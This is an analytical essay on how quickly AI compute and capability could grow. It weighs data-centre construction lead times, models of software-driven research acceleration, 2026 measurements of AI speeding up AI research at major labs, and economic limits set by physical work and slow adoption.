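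The same analysts still reject the claim that half of 2026 capacity would be late. They argue that Sightline took announcements at face value, including some from developers with no customer, financing or equipment on order. They also say that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. In six months, their own forecast of what the big cloud companies would finish in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1%, and their forecast for data centres owned by outside landlords by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells a rival data service, so it has a reason to criticise Sightline's. However, Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF, also gives a much higher figure than Sightline, with more than 23 GW under construction worldwide in September 2025.

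No complete count of 2026 openings exists yet. At least three of the five gigawatt-scale sites missed Epoch's forecasts by more than three months, which suggests that SynMax was right to expect long delays at large projects. But New Carlisle, Colossus 2, Abilene and Prometheus together added about 2.6 GW of IT power between December 2025 and November 2026, about half of what Sightline had found under construction worldwide. This makes Sightline's count look too low. Sightline was probably right that many announced projects would slip, and SemiAnalysis was probably right that few of them were ever likely to open in 2026.

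Local opposition may matter more for later years. In the first quarter of 2026, developers delayed or cancelled at least 75 projects worth over $130 billion in response to opposition, and the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833, according to research reported by Fortune (2026). SemiAnalysis counters that opponents mostly stop projects that exist only on paper. For example, when Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, developers had plans for less than 5 MW there. But the projects still on paper in 2026 include those that would open in 2029.

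Delays of a few months have a modest effect on total compute. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year and every project opened three months late, the world would have about 21% less compute at any given date than it would without the delays. If only 40% of projects were late, the loss would be about 8%. In both cases compute would still grow 2.6-fold a year. Growth would slow only if the delays kept getting longer.

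### The argument that lead times will keep growing

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that the time it takes to build data centres would slow compute growth. An AI company can rent a little more compute the same day, but has to wait for someone to build it if it needs much more.

| Company's investment in compute | What it has to do | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
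| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power station | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | Add tools to a chip plant | 2 |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip plant | 4–5 |

The lead time rises by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, or about a year for each tenfold increase. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have $1 trillion of compute around 2030, but Epoch expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

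One extra year per tenfold increase in spending would explain less than two years of the five-year delay, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases. The rest comes from Epoch's assumption that investors proceed in rounds, paying for some compute and waiting to see what it earns before paying for more. Because the rounds happen one after another, their extra waits add up.

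Epoch doesn't show its calculation, but a simple version gives nearly the same answer. It assumes that each round increases compute 2.2-fold and would take a year at current lead times. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one, so each round takes about four months longer than the last.

| Round | Compute ($ billion) | Year reached at constant lead times | Extra wait in this round (months) | Total delay (months) | Year reached with growing lead times |
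|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 2026 | 4 | 4 | 2026 |
| 2 | 73 | 2027 | 8 | 12 | 2028 |
| 3 | 160 | 2028 | 12 | 25 | 2030 |
| 4 | 351 | 2029 | 16 | 41 | 2032 |
| 5 | 773 | 2030 | 21 | 62 | 2035 |

In general, if compute grows by a factor g in each round and every tenfold increase adds a years to the lead time, the total delay after n rounds is

$$a \,\log_{10}(g)\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

The delay grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, which is why it is small at first and large later.

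The result is sensitive to both assumptions. The essay says near its end that lead times might increase by only "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, although it uses a year everywhere else. Eight months would make the total delay in the table about three and a half years, and four months would make it less than two. If investors instead paid for a tenfold increase in one round and the remaining fivefold in a second, they would wait for results only twice, and the delay would be under three years even at a full year per tenfold increase.

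The biggest uncertainty is whether investors wait for one data centre to be finished before ordering the next. If they don't, a longer lead time delays the whole series once, rather than adding a delay to each round. Epoch concedes that investors might not need to wait if benchmarks became good enough to predict what a model would earn.

### What a perfect planner would do

*GATE* (2025), an economic model also built by Epoch AI, gives almost the opposite answer. In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximise the total value of present and future consumption. More compute lets AI do more of the tasks that people do now, which raises output and makes it possible to buy still more compute. Automating most work is so valuable that the best plan is to invest an enormous amount at once. The lead-time essay gives the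 model's figure as $25 trillion, which it calls dubious.

*GATE* slows the planner down with what economists call an adjustment cost. A company buying a few thousand chips pays about the same for each one, but a world that tries to expand chip production very quickly pays more and more for each extra unit of compute. The adjustment cost represents bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, such as the shortage of lithography machines. If buying ten times as many chips in a year tripled the price of each, for example, the bill would be 30 times as large. A planner who expected AI to automate most work might still think that worth paying.

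Adjustment costs make it expensive to build quickly, but lead times can make it impossible. No amount of money will get a new chip plant to full production in six months. The lead-time essay points out that *GATE* doesn't model such waits very explicitly. The planner in *GATE* also counts benefits to everyone in the world, while a real investor cares only about their own profit.

The planner in the basic version also knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each task. An optional version of *GATE* drops this assumption, so the planner has to learn from results and may invest more cautiously. This is closer to Epoch's picture of investors who commit money one round at a time.

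### Spending and compute in 2025 and 2026

Actual investment has been far below the *GATE* figure of $25 trillion. Arnold expected the 14 largest listed data centre operators to invest nearly $750 billion in 2026, about 3% of that figure, up from a little under $450 billion in 2025. Even at this level, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by five of the largest was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth would depend increasingly on outside money.

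The lead-time argument has been more accurate, but only partly. Lead times seem to grow with scale. xAI needed four months to get the first 100,000 chips running at Colossus and about 15 months to get the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s running at Colossus 2, using much the same methods. Colossus 2 took about 11 months longer for eleven times the compute, almost exactly as Epoch's rule predicts. However, this is only one comparison, and more than 270,000 of the H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 were running in less than eight months.

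Investors, however, have not waited for the results of one round before starting the next. Work had begun at all six of the other American Stargate sites by early 2026, when only two of Abilene's eight buildings were running. Amazon laid foundations for the next 14 buildings at New Carlisle before it had finished the previous two. As long as companies keep overlapping their projects, the delays won't build up as they do in the table.

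Growth figures don't yet show whether data centre build times are slowing compute growth. The first row of the table implies that a company's investment in compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. The 14 operators' spending grew about 1.7-fold, which is close to the slower rate, but that figure covers every kind of data centre, and a single year can't show a slowdown. Total AI compute still grew 2.6-fold over the year to November 2026. Compute can grow faster than spending because newer chips do more computing for the same money and power.

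The largest single sites show the same pattern. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months. The difference implies that computing power per watt at the largest sites has improved by about 40% a year. Growth had not slowed by the end of November 2026, when Colossus 2 had the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s, nearly 15 times as many as Colossus had in September 2024.

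Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that this pace won't last through 2027. Another year of it would require a site with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s by the end of 2027. Epoch expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million in February and a Google site called Goodnight to reach about 2 million in October. In October 2026 it cut its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Hyperion won't reach 2.8 million until its gas plants open at the end of 2028. Someone could still convert a large empty building in time, but any ordinary site that will reach that size by the end of 2027 should already be visible in satellite images.

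Total compute could keep growing at the same pace even if growth at the largest sites slows, because companies can spread their chips over more sites. Epoch's database already includes 99 sites, which Epoch estimates account for a little under half of the world's AI compute. Smaller sites are easier to power, and many can be built at once. If companies do spread out, total compute will depend less on how long a gigawatt site takes to build and more on how many chips factories can make.

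## How far AI can improve on the chips already installed

Better software gets more AI out of the same chips. For example, Whitfill and Wu mention that in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent found algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1%. This small gain required no new hardware. The strongest argument that capital turnover won't limit a takeoff in capability is that AI could take over this kind of research. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would make the software more efficient still, without any construction that outsiders could see.

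### When software progress speeds itself up

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed number of chips and an AI that can do everything its researchers do. If software efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling will take more work. Because the workforce has doubled, progress will speed up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slow down if it takes more. For progress to speed up, each doubling of the total research done so far must yield more than one doubling of efficiency.

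The table shows one case on each side of the line. In both, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. With strong returns, each doubling needs 1.6 times as much work as the one before, so doubling the total research yields about 1.5 doublings of efficiency. With weak returns, each doubling needs 2.5 times as much work as the one before, so doubling the total research yields about three quarters of a doubling.

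| Software efficiency | Months taken, strong returns | Months taken, weak returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 22 | 27 |
| 8 times | 29 | 46 |
| 16 times | 35 | 69 |
| 32 times | 40 | 98 |

With strong returns to research, each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, and efficiency would become infinite after five years. That can't happen, because every task must require some minimum amount of computing. The gap between today's software and that minimum therefore matters as much as the returns to research.

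A burst of progress is also possible with weak returns. If automation sped up research enough that the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, the weak-returns case would still produce about six doublings in the first year, or more than a 70-fold gain, before progress slowed down.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the distance to the limit. They put a 60% chance on a software explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, once AI can fully automate AI research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. It gives higher chances to the two loops that need new chips, with 65% for the one in which AI improves chip technology and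 80% for the one in which AI expands chip production. All these probabilities are informed judgements.

### Research also needs experiments

The calculation above leaves out the compute needed for experiments. AI researchers test their ideas by training and running models. If the number of researchers grows a hundredfold and the compute for experiments stays the same, most of them may end up waiting for chips.

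Whitfill and Wu describe research with a production function, which gives the output that a combination of inputs can produce. Let A be the efficiency of algorithms, K the compute for experiments and L the amount of research labour, human and AI. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

$$F(K, L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

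Here θ sets the scale and γ is the weight on compute. If φ is below one, proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms improve. If λ is below one, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory will use about 2% more compute per researcher. When σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is below one, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much adding more of the other can help.

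The next table shows how much research speeds up when labour increases but compute stays fixed. The calculation gives the two inputs equal weight and assumes no duplicated work.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
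| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers would only double its research speed. At 0.8, the limit would be a sixteenfold speed-up, which would be dramatic for as long as it lasted. Compute could therefore be a bottleneck and still allow anything from a minor gain to more than a decade of research in a year.

The elasticity also changes what a lasting software explosion requires. When σ is above one, Whitfill and Wu's condition is φ + λ > 1, which is the doubling test in different notation. They cite work by Ege Erdil and colleagues that found this condition may hold, though the evidence was mixed. When σ is below one, the condition becomes φ > 1, meaning ideas must get easier to find as algorithms improve. If that were true, human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu think φ > 1 is fairly implausible.

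### Why the estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, from only 27 yearly observations of four companies. Their baseline model gave 2.58. Their second model, which counts experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw compute, gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

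Both results come from the same history. The price of a unit of compute fell steeply relative to wages, and laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. Firms buy that much more of a cheaper input when it can substitute for labor. But the largest models were also growing, so the price of one experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as firms do when they can't manage without an input.

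Neither estimate deserves much confidence, and the second rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio of OpenAI's spending on research compute to its spending on training compute in 2024, one to three, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they concede that the estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The baseline is also doubtful, because adding the size of training runs changed the elasticity, which should not have happened if the model were right.

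How far AI can improve on installed chips depends most on whether researchers can learn about large models from small ones. If experiments at a thousandth of the scale are informative enough, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one at full scale. In the second model, this gives only a one-time gain unless AI's advantage over people at extrapolating keeps growing. A laboratory could also stop training large models for a while. If it had been using three times as much compute for training as for experiments, switching all the training compute to experiments would quadruple the amount available for research.

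AI may also be unable to do some of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a fixed stock of chips and separates two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency gives more AI work per chip, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If people must do a tenth of the work, and more AI work can't substitute for it, efficiency gains can speed up research at most tenfold, because people would then be spending all their time on that tenth. If capability gains halve the human share, the limit rises to twentyfold.

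### Adding the rest of the economy

Economic growth and progress in other fields can help sustain software research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled several research sectors that help one another. In their model, automation sets off a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one field speeds up others, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if each loop is too weak to do so alone.

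Their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. It produces a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite by then. They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. This is a serious argument against treating diminishing returns as decisive, but the six years start only once software research is fully automated.

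The economic loop also depends on physical capital. In the weak-returns case above, each doubling of efficiency needs 2.5 times as much work as the last but only doubles the number of AI researchers, so progress slows. If each doubling also earned enough to buy 30% more chips, the number of researchers would grow 2.6-fold and the next doubling would take slightly less time, but only if the chips arrived in time.

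AI compute has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, which means the stock grows by 25% in a little under three months. If that growth continued and labour were the only limit on research, doublings in the weak-returns case would settle at about one every three months. If chip deliveries stopped, each doubling would again take 25% longer than the last. The growth of the chip stock therefore determines how fast software can keep improving when returns are weak, but hardly matters when they are strong.

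### What AI companies measured in 2026

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on AI doing AI research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown significantly, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

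On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The following week, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but similar work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This suggests that compute was already scarce, since researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the chips.

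A follow-up in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how often agents succeed. In October, agents working unaided completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results were very uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run models. Usage is growing much faster than success. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, reports that the median researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

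Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real research is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. Benchmark trends imply that by September the best AI could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that the figure for actual work at OpenAI would be 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. This could be too low, because some tasks researchers attempt may be impossible. An agent can also be useful on much longer tasks than it can do reliably, since a researcher can check and correct its work. But the researcher then remains part of the process, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's earlier data needed at least one intervention.

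Google DeepMind has given mixed evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI development. In October, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

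Both statements can be true, since AI could do much of the work behind each new model without raising the overall pace if progress is also getting harder. The October finding deserves more weight because it came with measurements and was less flattering. Kavukcuoglu may know of more recent gains, but a month is too short to establish a new trend.

The best evidence of a real speed-up comes from Anthropic. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks there, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mostly on evidence that Anthropic redacted before publication. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025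 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A single doubling of pace doesn't show whether it compounds, which is what distinguishes strong returns from weak ones. The index also measures well-specified tasks, which are the kind AI does best.

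None of these companies had a fixed number of chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, but this doesn't show that progress would have continued if compute had stopped growing.

A speed-up of about two also cannot settle the dispute over substitution. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, which is a generous assumption, OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays would mean about four times the research labour. With fixed compute, that would speed up research 1.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.3-fold at 2.58. Both figures fall within the uncertainty in METR's estimate. They would differ widely only once AI labour was tens or hundreds of times human labour, so evidence that could settle the dispute would come late.

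### How many AI workers the chips could run

In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI workers is AK/c. K is now the compute available to run them, and c is the compute one worker needs with today's software (A = 1). Cumulative chip sales reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. At the recent growth rate, the total will be about 50 million in December 2026, assuming nearly all of the chips still run.

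The compute per worker is much less certain, but one way to estimate it is to count operations. A model does about two operations per active parameter (an adjustable number it uses at each step) for every token, or fragment of text, that it writes. A model with 200 billion active parameters therefore does about 400 billion operations per token. An H100 can do about a million billion operations a second, and if it achieves a fifth of that in practice, it can generate 500 tokens a second. A worker that writes 50 tokens a second, far faster than a person can type, would need a tenth of an H100.

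OpenAI's spending implies a much higher number of chips per agent. In August its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day and the top tenth more than $7,000. If the average was $3,100, an agent-workday cost about $1,000, or $125 an hour. If a third of that list price pays for chips, and an H100 rents for $2.35 an hour, each agent uses about 18 H100s.

| H100s per AI worker | Basis | Workers on all AI chips | Workers on 5% of them |
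|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Arithmetic of writing text | 500 million | 25 million |
| 1 | In between, for comparison | 50 million | 2.5 million |
| 18 | OpenAI's spending on agents | 2.8 million | 140,000 |

The lowest row is probably closest to how agents work now, because the arithmetic leaves out the compute agents use to reread long files and start other agents. Running day and night, 2.8 million agents would work as many hours as about 8 million full-time employees. But these agents fail at about half of the tasks that take a person a few hours, so they can't yet do the work of 8 million researchers. The estimate is of how many workers the installed chips could run if an AI that did the whole job needed no more compute than today's agents.

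Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* suggests that 100 million AIs of human ability would amount to superintelligence, according to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese account of it. The report's scenario starts with 1,000 such AIs and multiplies their number tenfold a year for five years. On the spending estimate, today's chips could run far more than 1,000 at the start, and a 36-fold gain in software efficiency would bring the total to 100 million without adding any chips. However, every chip would have to be used for these AIs, leaving none to serve customers.

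They would also have to run no experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 5% of the world's AI chips, the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, and uses half to run AI researchers and half for experiments. It could run about 70,000 researchers, each with 18 H100s for experiments. If it had 2,000 human researchers instead, each would have 625. Replacing the humans with AI would give the laboratory 35 times as many researchers but no more compute for experiments, so nearly all the gain would have to come from choosing better experiments or making each one use less compute.

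## How far output can rise with existing factories and infrastructure

Most businesses would face a problem similar to that laboratory's. AI could plan deliveries and design parts on existing chips, but someone still has to drive the lorry and run the machine that makes the part. How far output could rise without new machines depends on how much work needs only a computer and how much better people could do the rest.

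### Work that needs only a computer

The first three rows of the table come from Matthew Barnett's *Consequences of automating remote work*, an Epoch AI article that used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations. The last two come from Kording and Marinescu's *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), which collected measures of physical work.

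| Measure (United States) | Share |
|---|---|
| Tasks that people can do remotely | 34% of tasks |
| Occupations whose five most important tasks are all remote | 13% of occupations |
| Jobs that people can do entirely from home | 37% of jobs, 46% of wages |
| Manual occupations | 44% of jobs, 30% of earnings |
| Work that requires the use of feet or legs | 30% of workers |

The third row is from a study that Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman did during the pandemic, when people accepted remote versions of services they would normally want in person. The 13% figure is a better guide to full automation, because most occupations mix tasks that can be done remotely with tasks that can't. An AI that could do every remote task would still leave important work undone in most occupations.

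Remote work pays better than average. Labour receives about two thirds of US income, so 46% of wages is about 31% of GDP.

### Why more intelligence runs into a ceiling

Kording and Marinescu divide the economy into a physical sector, which changes things in the world, and an intelligence sector, which works out how to do it well. They count surgery and classroom teaching as physical, because someone has to be there. Each sector combines capital with labour, and the two sectors together produce total output:

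$$P = \left(\alpha_P K_P^{\rho_P} + (1-\alpha_P) L_P^{\rho_P}\right)^{1/\rho_P}$$

$$I = \left(\alpha_I^{1-\rho_I} K_I^{\rho_I} + (1-\alpha_I)^{1-\rho_I} L_I^{\rho_I}\right)^{\theta_I/\rho_I}$$

$$Y = \left(\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

P is physical output, I is the output of the intelligence sector and Y is total output. K_P is machines and buildings, K_I is AI (computing power adjusted for software efficiency), and L_P and L_I are the workers in each sector. α_I is the share of intelligence tasks that AI does. θ_I, set at 0.94, slightly reduces the return to a bigger intelligence sector. α_P and τ are weights, and each ρ sets an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − ρ).

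AI replaces people easily within the intelligence sector, where the elasticity of substitution is 2.2. The elasticity between the intelligence and physical sectors is only 0.6, which makes ρ about −0.67. The term I^ρ, or 1/I^0.67, therefore shrinks towards zero as AI grows. Output approaches τ^(1/ρ)P, a fixed multiple of physical output, and further AI adds almost nothing.

Output may be able to rise a lot with existing machines. Kording and Marinescu estimate, very roughly, that computers had taken over 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018. In their baseline model, with the same machines and with workers free to move into physical jobs, output rises from that starting point to 1.9 times its level once AI does every intelligence task, and to about six times with unlimited AI. Doubling the stock of machines would raise that upper limit by another 50%. These figures aren't forecasts, because Kording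 and Marinescu chose some of the weights to illustrate an effect on wages. They also had no direct measurement of the elasticity of substitution between the intelligence and physical sectors, so they used the one between capital and labour in US manufacturing.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find the same kind of limit by treating every task in the economy as a weak link, so that the scarcest tasks hold back the total. Suppose AI does some set of tasks without limit, and that those tasks account for a share s of income today. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

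$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Kording and Marinescu's model gives the same formula if physical output stays fixed.

| Tasks that AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of income | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work, 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
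| Intelligence sector in Kording and Marinescu's baseline, 63% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 20 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work would raise output by just under 20%. Their best evidence is the history of computers. Computing power has become far cheaper and more plentiful, yet its share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. An input's share falls in this way when it gets cheaper but can't easily replace other inputs. Until recently, however, computers could do only a narrow range of tasks, and an AI that can do any office job might replace other inputs more easily.

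### The case for a higher ceiling

Barnett thinks the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work is far above one, because US output fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, although about a third of workers had switched to working from home. Barnett calculates that if AI supplied 100 to 1,000 times as much remote work, and half of the people it displaced moved to other jobs, GDP would double with an elasticity of 0.5 and rise more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10.

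*Comment on Barnett (2025)* objects that the work that moved online in 2020 was the easiest to move. The objection is strong, because accountants' ability to work from home during the pandemic is weak evidence that more accounting can make up for a shortage of bricklayers. The comment also models an economy of accounting and bricklaying firms in which the elasticity of substitution starts above 10 but falls as remote work becomes abundant, and output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting point. With other settings, output in the same model rises fiftyfold, so the model shows that output can hit a ceiling unexpectedly but doesn't establish how high that ceiling would be.

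Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 and makes a different criticism of Jones and Tonetti, that they assume a fixed list of tasks. They treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, such as ploughing with a tractor instead of an ox, and leave out inventions that make an old task unnecessary, as a video call can do for a flight. The more inventions of the second kind AI finds, the less the remaining physical tasks limit output. Nobody knows how many it could find for food, housing and transport.

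### Whether AI could make physical work more productive

The weak-link calculations leave people's skill at physical tasks alone. In their long-run simulations, Jones and Tonetti let it improve by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose largely by judgement. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect it to jump. They imagine manual workers wearing phones or other sensors, so that AI can watch what each person does and advise them as they work. AI would also redesign whole production processes and coordinate large projects. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, before robots take over the work. The estimate multiplies three gains: about 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run organisations and 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs. (The product is 12, which they round down.)

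For the first gain, they cite studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average ones, and US labourers' pay, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour. AI instruction could close the part of the gap that comes from knowledge, such as a mechanic's skill at finding a fault. It would help much less where output depends on strength, dexterity or the speed of a production line. The trials that Kording and Marinescu review found gains of 15% to 56% from AI in jobs such as writing and programming, while Danish workers who used chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. Because these studies covered early systems and mostly office tasks, they don't rule out a doubling of output in manual work, but that would be well above any gain they found.

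One reader of the essay thought a doubling was too low, because the best workers can be many times better than average. Davidson and Hadshar cite a study in which workers three standard deviations above the median produced 25 times as much. Such large differences are more plausible in sales or research than in bricklaying.

The threefold gain from better organisation is harder to defend. Top firms are about three times as productive as the average, but they often have better machines and workers too, so this gain overlaps with the first. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2011) reports that in a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes nearly twice as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th. If the median plant is proportionally halfway between them, raising it to the 90th percentile would increase its output only about 1.4-fold. In China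 and India the gap is more than fivefold, so the same improvement would more than double the median plant's output.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested the effect of better management by giving free consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, mainly because the plants had fewer defects and smaller inventories. AI might give better advice than these consultants and could keep giving it for years, though the gains at the Lawrence cotton mill took two decades.

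The number of manual workers could double if office jobs disappear. This would require about 43% of other workers to switch if 30% of all workers do manual jobs now, or nearly 80% if 44% do. But without more equipment, doubling the workforce raises output by only 40% in Kording and Marinescu's model of the physical sector.

Night shifts could raise output by more than that, because they use machines that would otherwise stand idle. A factory that runs 80 hours a week could in principle double its output by running 160. The Federal Reserve estimates that US factories have run at roughly 75% to 80% of capacity in most recent years, but it defines capacity by a realistic work schedule, which leaves out many of the hours when a plant is normally shut. Steelworks, refineries and chemical plants have much less room to increase output, since they already run day and night. If they work at 77% of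 capacity, they can produce about 30% more, and the factories that use their steel and plastics can't increase output by much more than that without using less material per product or drawing down stocks.

With Kording and Marinescu's baseline values, twice as many workers, each twice as productive, would raise physical output about 1.8-fold if the machines stay the same. Multiplying this by 1.4 for better organisation gives a 2.5-fold rise, while using Davidson and Hadshar's factor of three instead gives 5.4. A tenfold rise would require far longer operating hours in nearly every industry, or a switch to much more valuable products. Even a 2.5-fold rise over five years would mean growth of 20% a year, several times the normal rate in rich economies. It could happen only once, because workers and machines can't keep getting closer to their best performance.

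AI could also operate some existing machines. AI Frontiers notes that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but people had to program every movement in advance, which was expensive. Skilled operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which shows that machines can do delicate work when they are controlled well enough. The limit is how many such machines exist. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, while the world has hundreds of millions of manual workers.

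### Organisations that adopt slowly

Even gains that need no new equipment may come slowly. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, argues that the least productive parts of an economy tend to become a larger share of it, and that many of them are public or subsidised bodies that will be slow to use AI well. If AI found good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, the speed of regulatory approval would become the constraint. Cowen expects AI to add half a percentage point a year to growth, which he calls "very much a guess". At that rate, output would take about 180 years to reach 2.5 times what it would have been without AI.

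The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI products spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change, which they expect to take decades. They distinguish this spread from progress in AI methods and from the building of useful products. They say it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For example, the systems used to predict who will reoffend or fall ill still rely mostly on decades-old statistical methods, they note, because institutions need tools they can check.

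Surveys of early adoption give some support to both arguments. According to one report that Kording and Marinescu cite, 40% of firms had deployed general-purpose chatbots by 2025, but only 5% had succeeded with AI tools built for their own business. The firms already had the computers they needed, so the delay had little to do with equipment. Weaknesses in the AI of the time may have contributed, and better models would remove them.

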